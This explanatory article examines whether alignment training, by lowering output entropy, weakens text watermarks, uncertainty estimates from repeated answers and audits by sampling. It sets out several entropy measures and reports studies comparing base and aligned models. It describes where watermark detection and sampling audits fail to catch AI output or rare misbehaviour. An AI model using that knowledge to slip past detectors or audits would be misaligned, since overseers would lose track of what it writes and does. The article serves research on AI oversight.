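# Does alignment training's loss of entropy weaken watermarking, uncertainty estimates and auditing by sampling?

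## Sampling, alignment training and the argument at issue

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment, then draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Three kinds of safety tool use this variation. Text watermarks place a statistical signal in it so that someone can later tell which system wrote a passage. Uncertainty estimates compare several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. Audits sample many replies to look for rare misbehaviour.

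Developers rarely release a model without training it further, often on human judgements of which replies are better. This further training, known as alignment training, usually makes the model's replies more alike. Some researchers have argued that it undermines watermarking, uncertainty estimates or auditing by sampling. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the training removes and what each tool uses.

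### How a model draws its next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a model has a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the network computes a score for every token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These probabilities depend heavily on context. Nearly all the probability is on one token after "The capital of France is", while it is spread over a great many after "The story begins with".

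The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Over hundreds of tokens such products become extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.61 for 0.01. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A token's surprisal is its log-probability with the minus sign removed. The average surprisal of a distribution is its Shannon entropy, the most common of several measures of how widely the probability spreads.

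Aboulalaâ compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The piece the dart hits determines the next token. The network sets the lengths before the throw, and the dart's position is an ordinary random number that carries no information about language. Many text watermarks use a secret key to influence where the dart lands. The most likely token is drawn most often, but if its probability is 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing it ten times in a row is about 1 in 2,900.

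Whoever runs the model can change how it picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2.

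Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales. With p = 0.9 and four tokens at 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it keeps three, because the top two add up to only 0.85. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, after two other approaches had failed on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, and unrestricted sampling produced nonsense. They attributed the nonsense to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% at each step, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and everything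 after it builds on the mistake.

Lowering the temperature or p makes outputs more predictable without changing the model. These settings also vary between applications. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such methods, that people usually find a suitable temperature for each application by trial and error. Comparing two models' entropy therefore means little unless the researcher holds these settings fixed.

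### From base model to aligned model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt but does not necessarily answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) explains that a base model may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

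Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, so the model learns the question-and-answer format.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to make replies with high reward-model scores more likely, usually with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

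Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human preference with a check that a computer can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

An aligned model is one that has gone through any of these later stages to shape its behaviour. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and some developers now train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one final model. Because training recipes vary this much, a claim about what alignment training does to entropy could be true of some and false of others.

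### Three uses of randomness

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a student's essay came from a particular chatbot. If the chatbot's provider has watermarked its text, a detector that holds the secret key can score the essay and compare the score with a threshold. The most serious error here is a false accusation. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a school that checks 10,000 honest essays will falsely accuse about 100 students. Operators therefore choose a threshold that keeps this rate very low, then measure the share of watermarked texts that still score above the threshold. One reason for interest in watermarks is that detectors that rely on style alone can have higher false-positive rates for some groups, such as non-native speakers, as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri,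 See and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes gave this answer and sometimes gave G12D, a different mutation. A single reply looks confident, but asking the same question repeatedly exposes the inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and measured how the replies spread over the groups.

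Researchers commonly judge such a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The same measure works for watermark detectors, with watermarked and human texts in place of wrong and right answers. Because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most watermarked texts at the strict threshold that a school would need.

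To audit a customer-service assistant before release, a company might draw a thousand replies and search them for profanity directed at customers. If the assistant swears at customers once in 100,000 replies, the search has about a 1% chance of finding a case. After release, at a million replies a day, customers would see about ten cases daily. *PosteriorBench*, by Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding such rare behaviour, starts from this problem, noting that evaluators usually sample and inspect many transcripts, but the public calls a released model more often, and on more varied inputs, than any tester does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts the difference in scale at orders of magnitude in many cases.

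### The argument and what would refute it

The case against alignment training has three premises:

1. Alignment training lowers the entropy of a model's outputs.
2. Watermarks, uncertainty estimates from repeated answers, and audits by sampling each need entropy in those outputs.
3. The entropy that training removes is of the kind the method needs, and training removes enough of it to matter in use.

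Parts of this argument are already standard in the literature. Dathathri and colleagues, who built the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, write that the watermark becomes less effective when the model has less entropy, and that RLHF can reduce entropy. Bahri and Wieting (2025) make the same two points in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*. For uncertainty estimates, Liu (2026) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that comparing sampled answers provides no signal if they all agree, whether they are right or wrong. The argument extends to auditing by analogy. If a model concentrates on a few typical replies, an auditor may learn little more from a thousand samples than from ten. The argument can hold for one tool and fail for another, so each needs its own test.

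*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes generation as a path through a branching tree, and alignment training as lowering entropy by leaving fewer branches worth taking. It would count against this claim if a base model and its aligned descendant gave equally varied replies to the same prompts at the same temperature and top-p. Testing this requires the developer to publish both models, and ideally every stage in between, as some now do. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of another effect of alignment training, lists checkpoints after each stage for two fully open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 3 7B also has a branch that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can use these checkpoints to find the stage at which entropy falls, if it does.

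Entropy also depends on the prompt. Bahri and Wieting contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about the John Muir Trail. There are only a few natural ways to state the mountain's location, whereas the number of acceptable haikus is practically unlimited, so a watermark will be easier to detect in the haiku. Anyone who measured an aligned model on factual questions and a base model on stories would therefore find a gap that alignment training did not cause.

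Not all of a base model's variety is useful to users. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated facts about legislation and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model, produced two relevant sentences and stopped. Few users would miss the unrelated facts, although that text could have helped carry a watermark.

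The claim that each method needs entropy would be false if some version of the method worked on a model that always returned the same reply. This seems impossible for a watermark that acts on the draw, because it would have no alternative replies to steer towards. Ten identical answers would not measure doubt either, though the log-probabilities inside a single answer might still help, and Liu treats those as a separate signal. The claim is more doubtful for audits, which are meant to find out how the released model behaves, because a model with few typical replies may be easier to describe. The number of draws needed to find a rare behaviour depends on that behaviour's own probability. An auditor who keeps drawing until it appears will need, on average, one divided by that probability, so 100,000 draws for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies. Alignment training could raise or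 lower that probability whatever it does to overall entropy.

Most of the dispute depends on which kind of entropy is lost and how much. Long replies about Mount Whitney can vary in wording while giving the same location. A watermark can use that variation, but an uncertainty estimate based on meaning will register only agreement. Replies about sotorasib can be identical except for the final letter of the mutation, which makes the doubt obvious but leaves a watermark almost no variation to use. So the effect on uncertainty estimates can't be inferred from a measured fall in entropy per token, nor the effect on watermarks from a loss of variety in meaning. When an answer is right, a user should want all ten samples to agree on it. And when a model has absorbed a common misconception from its training data, repeated sampling misses the error, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, with or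 without alignment. Alignment training would therefore damage uncertainty estimates only on questions where the base model's answers vary and the aligned model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Longer texts can make up for a loss of entropy because they contain more evidence of a watermark. A fall in entropy that prevents detection in a two-sentence reply may make little difference to a long essay. The premise would fail for a given tool if its error rates on aligned models stayed close to those on their base models, at the text lengths, sampling settings and false-positive rates that people use.

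## Shannon entropy, min-entropy and other measures of spread

Suppose one language model chooses evenly among four words, while another picks one word 70% of the time and divides the remaining 30% equally among thirteen others. The two choices have almost the same Shannon entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability. But the second has only about a quarter of the min-entropy of the first, because min-entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely word. A finding that alignment training lowers entropy therefore means little unless the researchers name the measure and state whether they applied it to tokens, whole replies or meanings.

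### From surprisal to entropy

All the measures start from the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The surprisal of a single outcome x is

surprisal(x) = log₂(1 / p(x))

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Like log-probabilities, surprisals add up over the tokens of a reply.

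Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, points out that "empirical entropy" in work on watermarks is the same quantity as "Shannon information content" in a standard textbook. The term "empirical entropy" comes from Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, who interpret it as the number of random bits it took to draw a particular output.

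Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = Σ p(x) × log₂(1 / p(x))

Shannon entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It is highest when all N possible outcomes are equally likely, at log₂ N bits, so the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about 15.6 bits. Shannon entropy is also the smallest average number of bits per outcome needed to record a long series of independent draws. That makes it a good measure of total information over many draws, though not necessarily a good guide to the next one.

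Collision entropy measures how often two draws match:

H₂ = −log₂ Σ p(x)²

The sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes is the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome. An auditor needs this number to know how often a second sample will repeat the first.

Min-entropy depends only on the most likely outcome:

H∞ = −log₂(max p(x))

Min-entropy measures how hard the outcome is to guess in one try. No outcome can have a surprisal lower than the min-entropy.

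In the even choice among four tokens, each token has probability 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits, so the average and minimum surprisal are both 2 bits. Two draws match with probability 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which also gives 2 bits.

In the lopsided choice, the favourite has a surprisal of 0.51 bits, and each of the thirteen others, at a probability of about 0.023, has 5.44 bits. The Shannon entropy is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 5.44, or about 1.99 bits. Two draws match with probability 0.497, almost always because both are the favourite, so the collision entropy is 1.01 bits. The min-entropy is the favourite's surprisal, 0.51 bits.

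Min-entropy never exceeds collision entropy, and collision entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy. All three depend on the probability of the outcome drawn. Min-entropy is the negative logarithm of the largest value this probability can take. Collision entropy is the negative logarithm of its average, which can't be more than the largest value. Shannon entropy is the average of the negative logarithm, which is never less than the negative logarithm of the average because the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises. The three measures are equal only when all the possible outcomes are equally likely.

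How much the three measures differ depends on the tail of unlikely tokens. If 1,300 tokens share the 0.3 probability instead of thirteen, Shannon entropy doubles to 3.98 bits, while collision entropy rises only from 1.01 to 1.03 bits and min-entropy stays at 0.51. A training method that trimmed the tail without changing the most likely token's probability could therefore greatly reduce Shannon entropy while barely changing the other two.

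Sampling settings such as temperature also change the entropy of some distributions more than others. At a temperature of 0.5, the even choice still has 2 bits of entropy because its options remain equally likely, while the lopsided choice falls from 1.99 bits to 0.16. Two models with the same Shannon entropy at a temperature of 1 may therefore differ more than tenfold in entropy at the temperature an application uses.

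In practice, language models choose tokens unevenly. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured Shannon entropy and collision entropy in three small open models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Shannon entropy ranged from 3.4 to 5.5 bits per token, but it was always about 1.6 times the collision entropy. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has nearly the same ratio, with 0.47 bits of Shannon entropy and 0.29 of collision entropy. The gap affects estimates of how much text it takes to trace a passage to one user. The paper did not compare a base model with its aligned descendant, so the steady ratio is not evidence that alignment training lowers the two measures in proportion.

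### Spike entropy

Some watermarks need a measure of their own. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that randomly sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, then raises the logits of the green tokens. When many tokens have similar logits, this strongly favours green ones. When one token is nearly certain, it wins whichever list it is on. The strength of the watermark therefore depends on how far the probability piles up on one or a few tokens, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined spike entropy to measure this:

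S = Σ p(x) / (1 + z × p(x))

The number z, called the modulus, depends on the size of the green list and on how much the watermark raises its logits. Spike entropy is not measured in bits. It ranges from 1/(1 + z), when one token is certain, to N/(N + z), when N tokens are equally likely. A modulus of 1 corresponds to a strict version of the watermark that puts half the vocabulary on the red list and bans those tokens. At that setting the minimum is 0.50, and the even choice among four tokens scores 0.80 while the lopsided choice scores 0.70, even though the two have the same Shannon entropy.

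The modulus z can change which of two distributions has the higher S. For large z, z × S is roughly the number of tokens with probabilities above 1/z. At z = 100 this number is about 4 for the even choice and 10 for the lopsided one, which reverses their order. For small z, S is approximately 1 − z × Σ p(x)², so it falls as the chance of a collision rises. The settings that Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed in most detail have a modulus of about 0.76, so a dominant token lowers S.

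When one token is much more likely than the others, Shannon entropy overstates how strong a signal a watermark can carry. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a watermark for binary tokens that biases each output bit towards a secret bit as far as it can without changing the model's probabilities. If the less likely value of the output has probability p, the two bits match with probability 1/2 + p. They always match at p = 0.5, but at p = 0 they match half the time, which is no better than chance. At p = 0.1 they match 60% of the time, a fifth of the greatest possible gain over chance, yet the Shannon entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits, nearly half its maximum.

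### Tokens, whole responses and meanings

Each of these measures applies to any set of outcomes, which for a language model can be tokens, complete responses or the meanings of responses.

Entropy per token is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over the response. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that this estimate of uncertainty takes little compute, since it needs only one response and no comparison with others. Over a long text, the average is the entropy rate. Raising 2 to the number of bits per token gives the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step, so two bits correspond to four choices. The lopsided distribution also has a branching factor of almost four, although one token accounts for 70% of the draws.

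Human writing has an entropy rate too, which researchers estimate with a statistical model of the text. Räz cites estimates from 1997 of 0.92 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.78 for two novels by Jane Austen and 2.12 for two by James Joyce. Räz stresses that a higher rate does not mean better writing, since a string of random digits would have a higher rate than any of these texts.

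The entropy of a whole response follows from the entropies of its tokens by the chain rule, which *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) gives in its classical form:

H(U, V) = H(U) + H(V | U)

The entropy of two parts together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second once the first is known. Applying this rule token by token gives a total of 300 bits for a 200-token response that averages 1.5 bits per token. If alignment training reduced the average to 1 bit but lengthened the response to 300 tokens, the total would still be 300 bits. When training also changes length, entropy per token can therefore fall while entropy per response stays the same or rises.

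Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers estimate Shannon entropy by drawing several responses and averaging their surprisals. This estimate is known as predictive entropy. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, computes it from ten samples. It also describes a variant that divides each response's surprisal by its length before averaging. Without that step, long responses tend to look more uncertain simply because they are long.

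Neither calculation distinguishes uncertainty about the facts from variation in phrasing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia is equally likely to reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "That would be Canberra". The response has 2 bits of entropy, even though all four replies name the same city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) criticizes token-level uncertainty in general for mixing uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it.

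Semantic entropy removes the phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) defines it by adding up the probabilities of all the responses that share a meaning, then taking the Shannon entropy of the totals:

SE = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the total probability of the responses with meaning c

All four replies about Canberra belong to one group with a total probability of 1, so their semantic entropy is zero.

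A simpler version needs only the text of the samples, because it replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two answers together if a separate language model assigns a probability above 0.5 to each answer implying the other. If seven of ten answers have one meaning and three another, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. With ten samples, it cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however uncertain the model is. Dividing by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, here 0.27, and makes results from different numbers of samples easier to compare.

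Since every response has one meaning under a given grouping, the chain rule splits its entropy in two:

H(response) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

Suppose a model is asked whether two drugs are safe together. Half the time it replies "No", and otherwise it uses one of four equally likely wordings of "yes". The response has 2 bits of entropy. One bit is doubt about the answer, which is the semantic entropy. The other comes from wording, since "yes" has 2 bits of wording entropy and occurs half the time. If training left only one wording of "yes" but kept the probabilities of yes and no, the response would lose half its entropy and the semantic entropy would not change. The response would keep its 2 bits if training instead made the model always answer yes, with the same four wordings equally likely, but the semantic entropy would fall to zero. Total entropy alone therefore doesn't show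 whether training has removed variety in wording or doubt about the answer.

Low average entropy per token can also hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two dates for a treaty. It picks one with its first token, then writes 99 more tokens of explanation that follow from that date almost with certainty. The response has about 1 bit of entropy over 100 tokens, an average of 0.01 bits per token, but the semantic entropy is still 1 bit. An observer who draws ten responses will very probably see both dates, while one who averages entropy over the tokens of a single response could easily miss the only uncertain step.

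*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes the opposite case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its semantic entropy is zero, but the tokens of that answer have low probability. Sampling at a low temperature can produce this. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 raises the 0.6 to 0.98, and ten samples will all agree about 84% of the time. Anyone who can read the model's original probabilities can still see the 0.6.

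### When the average misleads

Shannon entropy can be high even when most outputs are predictable. For example, a model might respond to a certain prompt with a fixed refusal 90% of the time and otherwise write one of 2²⁰⁰ equally likely essays, so the choice of essay carries 200 bits.

By the chain rule, the Shannon entropy is the entropy of the choice between refusing and writing, 0.47 bits, plus a tenth of 200 bits. The total of about 20 bits corresponds to more than a million equally likely responses, but nine users in ten receive the same refusal. The refusal has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, which is also the min-entropy. The collision entropy is 0.30 bits. An essay has a surprisal of about 203 bits, 200 for the choice of essay and about 3 for the one-in-ten chance that the model writes one, so no response has a surprisal near the average of 20 bits.

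A watermark detector can't flag the refusal, because a person could type the same sentence without using the model. If the watermark is to leave the model's behaviour indistinguishable from the original, the model must still refuse 90% of the time. So at most about 10% of its responses can carry a detectable mark, despite the 20 bits of entropy. Christ and colleagues prove this for a model with the same structure, which usually stops at once and occasionally emits a long random string. Their proof works however high the entropy is and however rare the long outputs are, so no level of Shannon entropy guarantees detection.

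Longer texts do not always solve the problem. Li and colleagues give the example of a source that decides at the start, with equal probability, either to emit zeros forever or to emit fair coin flips forever. Half of its texts have a surprisal of at most 1 bit, whatever their length, although its entropy rate of half a bit per symbol implies an average of about 500 bits for a text of 1,000 symbols. A chatbot that sometimes recites a memorised passage and sometimes writes freely would resemble this source, and its average entropy would overstate how well a watermark could work in the recited text.

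Min-entropy avoids this mistake by measuring the worst case, the surprisal of the most likely response. Christ and colleagues begin with a simple watermark that assumes high min-entropy for every prompt, meaning that every possible response has high surprisal. This assumption makes the analysis easy, but it fails for any prompt with one obvious answer. In the example above, it would also exclude the essays because of the refusal, even though the essays have plenty of surprisal.

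Their main guarantee therefore concerns the surprisal of the output that the model actually produced. If that surprisal reaches a threshold, which depends on the length of the text, the chance that the detector misses the watermark is vanishingly small. The guarantee doesn't apply below the threshold. It covers the essays if they reach the threshold, but it doesn't cover the refusal, and it requires no assumption about the model's average surprisal. Since surprisals add up along a text, a version of the guarantee also covers an extract, such as a few paragraphs a student has copied from a longer response.

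The watermarking software can track surprisal during generation because it has the model's probabilities. The detector usually can't, because those probabilities depend on a prompt it doesn't have. A school that gets a negative result can't tell directly whether a student wrote the essay or a chatbot wrote something too predictable to watermark.

### Matching the measure to the use

The relevant measure varies even among watermarks. Räz notes that detection in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme depends on average spike entropy, while Christ and colleagues' scheme depends on accumulated surprisal. Both measures concern the choice of tokens, not the choice of meanings.

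An uncertainty estimate from repeated answers depends on semantic entropy, but a small sample may fail to reveal it. If one meaning has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, the semantic entropy is 0.29 bits. But ten answers will all have the likelier meaning about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), making the estimate zero. How often this happens depends mainly on the probability of the most likely meaning, which determines the min-entropy over meanings.

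The surprisal of the behaviour the auditor is looking for matters most in an audit. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a surprisal of 16.6 bits, and finding it takes about 2^16.6, or 100,000, draws on average. Collision entropy affects how much the auditor has to read. An auditor who draws 1,000 responses from the model that usually refuses will get about 900 copies of one sentence and 100 different essays. Software can discard the copies, so the auditor has less to read, but finding a flaw that occurs in 1% of the essays will still take 1,000 draws on average.

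| Use | Level | Measure it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Tokens, added up over the text | Surprisal of the text actually produced; average spike entropy for a green-list watermark |
| Uncertainty estimate from repeated answers | Meanings | Semantic entropy; min-entropy over meanings largely determines how often a small sample shows no disagreement |
| Audit by sampling | Whole responses | Surprisal of the behaviour sought; collision entropy determines how often two draws repeat each other |

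## How much alignment training narrows a model's outputs

Estimates of how much entropy alignment training removes differ widely. At one extreme, training cut a model's plausible choices for its next token from about twelve to little more than one. At the other, the number fell only from 1.23 to 1.16. In one family of open models, training removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning, while variety in vocabulary stayed the same or grew.

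The pseudonymous writer janus had already described this narrowing in a 2022 post called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical responses. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among replies to one prompt and across prompts, and O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the narrowing in creative tasks to the reward-based stage of training. More recent studies measure the loss of variety in newer models, some of which have public checkpoints from every training stage.

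### The branching factor of Llama models

Yang and colleagues derive the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, from a tree with B equally likely branches at each of N steps. Such a tree has an entropy of N × ln B nats, so for a reply with an entropy of H nats:

B = exp(H / N)

They estimate it by drawing 50 replies to each prompt. For short replies, they average the entropy of the next-token distribution over all steps. For long ones, they average the surprisal of the tokens drawn, which requires only one probability per step. A token's surprisal can be above or below the entropy at its step, but they prove that these differences average out as the reply gets longer. Fifty replies still miss some rare, unpredictable paths, so the estimates are lower bounds. The ratio between two models' estimates is more reliable than either estimate, since both err in the same direction.

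The main comparison covers Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and the continuation of random strings. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the base models' branching factor was roughly two to five times that of their aligned versions. Alignment therefore removed roughly 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token (the base-2 logarithm of the ratio). It affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

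The largest fall the paper reports is from 12 to 1.2, or 3.3 bits per token. The abstract places this fall at the beginning of the reply, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as averages. Averaged over a whole task, the gap came close to tenfold only on random strings, which few users would ask a chatbot to continue.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply goes on, in both base and aligned models. Yang and colleagues investigated why by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and letting it continue. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, so the decline seems to come from the model conditioning on its own earlier text. Alignment training lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early fall steeper.

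This decline makes reply length a confound. If aligned models write longer replies, their averages include more of the predictable later steps, which alone would make them look narrower. But Yang and colleagues also plotted the branching factor at each position, and the base models were still well above the aligned ones.

Another experiment tested whether a few words in an aligned style could make a base model predictable. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply, but whenever its top token had a low probability, a much smaller aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came near the start, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards, though less quickly on exam questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that base models already contain the predictable ways of replying, and that alignment training steers them towards these replies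 through stylistic words such as "Sure". The experiment supports this only in part, because the smaller model supplied words at the points where the base model had the most choice.

### The same model in and out of a conversation

If a suitable opening can make a base model predictable, an aligned model may be less predictable outside its usual setting. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats per token on ordinary web text.

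Part of that difference must come from the texts, since web pages are hard for any model to predict. So G. and Lindsey also measured the model's entropy on a fixed set of replies, some its own and some from other models, in three formats: as the model's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn, and with no conversation markers. In every format, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' text, and it was lowest when the model's own text appeared as the model's turn. In the base version of the model, entropy barely varied with who wrote the text and varied only modestly with format.

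Researchers normally prompt aligned models using a chat template, the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Yang and colleagues used the official templates for their aligned models, so their ratio combines the effects of training and the template. That is the right comparison for a chatbot, which always has the template, but it may overstate the loss of entropy for a developer who uses an aligned model to continue plain text.

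### Sampling settings and lighter training

The gap can almost disappear at a lower temperature. In a separate test on science questions, Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and put five worked examples in each prompt. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28. For the 8-billion pair, the figures were 1.35 and 1.31. The temperature and the examples had already removed nearly all of the base model's choice, so alignment training had little left to remove. The base model's answers were still less consistent, even though the average entropy per token was nearly the same. The standard deviation of its accuracy with one answer per question was 27.8 points, compared with 16.4 for the aligned version.

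Nucleus sampling can instead exaggerate the entropy gap between base and aligned models. Suppose an aligned model gives one token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. With a top-p of 0.9, the first token passes the threshold alone, so the measured entropy is zero. A base model whose most likely token had a probability of 0.85 would keep at least one alternative. Zero is the correct figure for a watermark that acts after the same truncation, because the other nine tokens are no longer available, but not for an application that samples from the full distribution.

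Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found much smaller losses. They trained Llama-7B and three models from the open Pythia family with supervised fine-tuning, then with either reinforcement learning or DPO, using a public set of human preferences. After each stage, they measured each model's perplexity on its own text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so on a model's own samples it measures much the same thing as the branching factor. For Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning and to 6.15 after DPO, a total loss of 0.2 bits per token. For the other three models, perplexity fell by between 5% and 10%.

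These numbers are not directly comparable with the Llama results. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and combined sampling with beam search, which keeps several partial replies and favours the most probable, so they did not measure ordinary samples from either version. They chose prompts to provoke toxic text and trained the models lightly, with very small step sizes for the two largest, whereas companies put their models through many rounds. The Pythia results are good evidence that these training stages do not cut entropy by any fixed factor, but weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

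### Entropy per token and entropy per reply

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, tested newer models from three developers. They drew 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task at a temperature of 1, keeping the 100 most likely tokens at every step. The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version:

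| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

Nine of the twelve pairs lost between 1.4 and 2.5 bits of entropy per token. The other three, all Qwen, lost less than one bit. In mathematics, Qwen lost only 0.08 bits because its base model was already almost as predictable as the aligned models.

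Base models are therefore an uneven standard of comparison, and their outputs are also less varied than the human writing they learned from. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared the outputs of the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models with their training data, and found that the outputs varied less for every model size, text length and sampling method tested.

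Cheng and colleagues argue that entropy per token leaves out half of the picture, because training also changes how long replies are. Their own measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the entropy of every step in a reply, including the choice of whether to stop. They prove that the average total equals the entropy of the complete reply, which has two parts:

Canopy Entropy = H(length) + H(text | length)

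In mathematics, coding and sentence completion, this total fell in every model, by between 27% and 97%. For stories, it fell by 64% in Llama, hardly changed in Qwen, and rose by 29% in Gemma, from 692 to 892 nats, even though Gemma's branching factor had fallen by three quarters. The aligned Gemma had fewer choices at each step but generally wrote longer stories.

Some of that rise comes from the base models failing to do the task. Cheng and colleagues found that base models often treated a request for a story as a short piece of text to finish. A base model that stops after a few lines has little total entropy, even if its entropy per word is high. Base models can also write too much, as in Lambert's example of one that answered and then rambled on.

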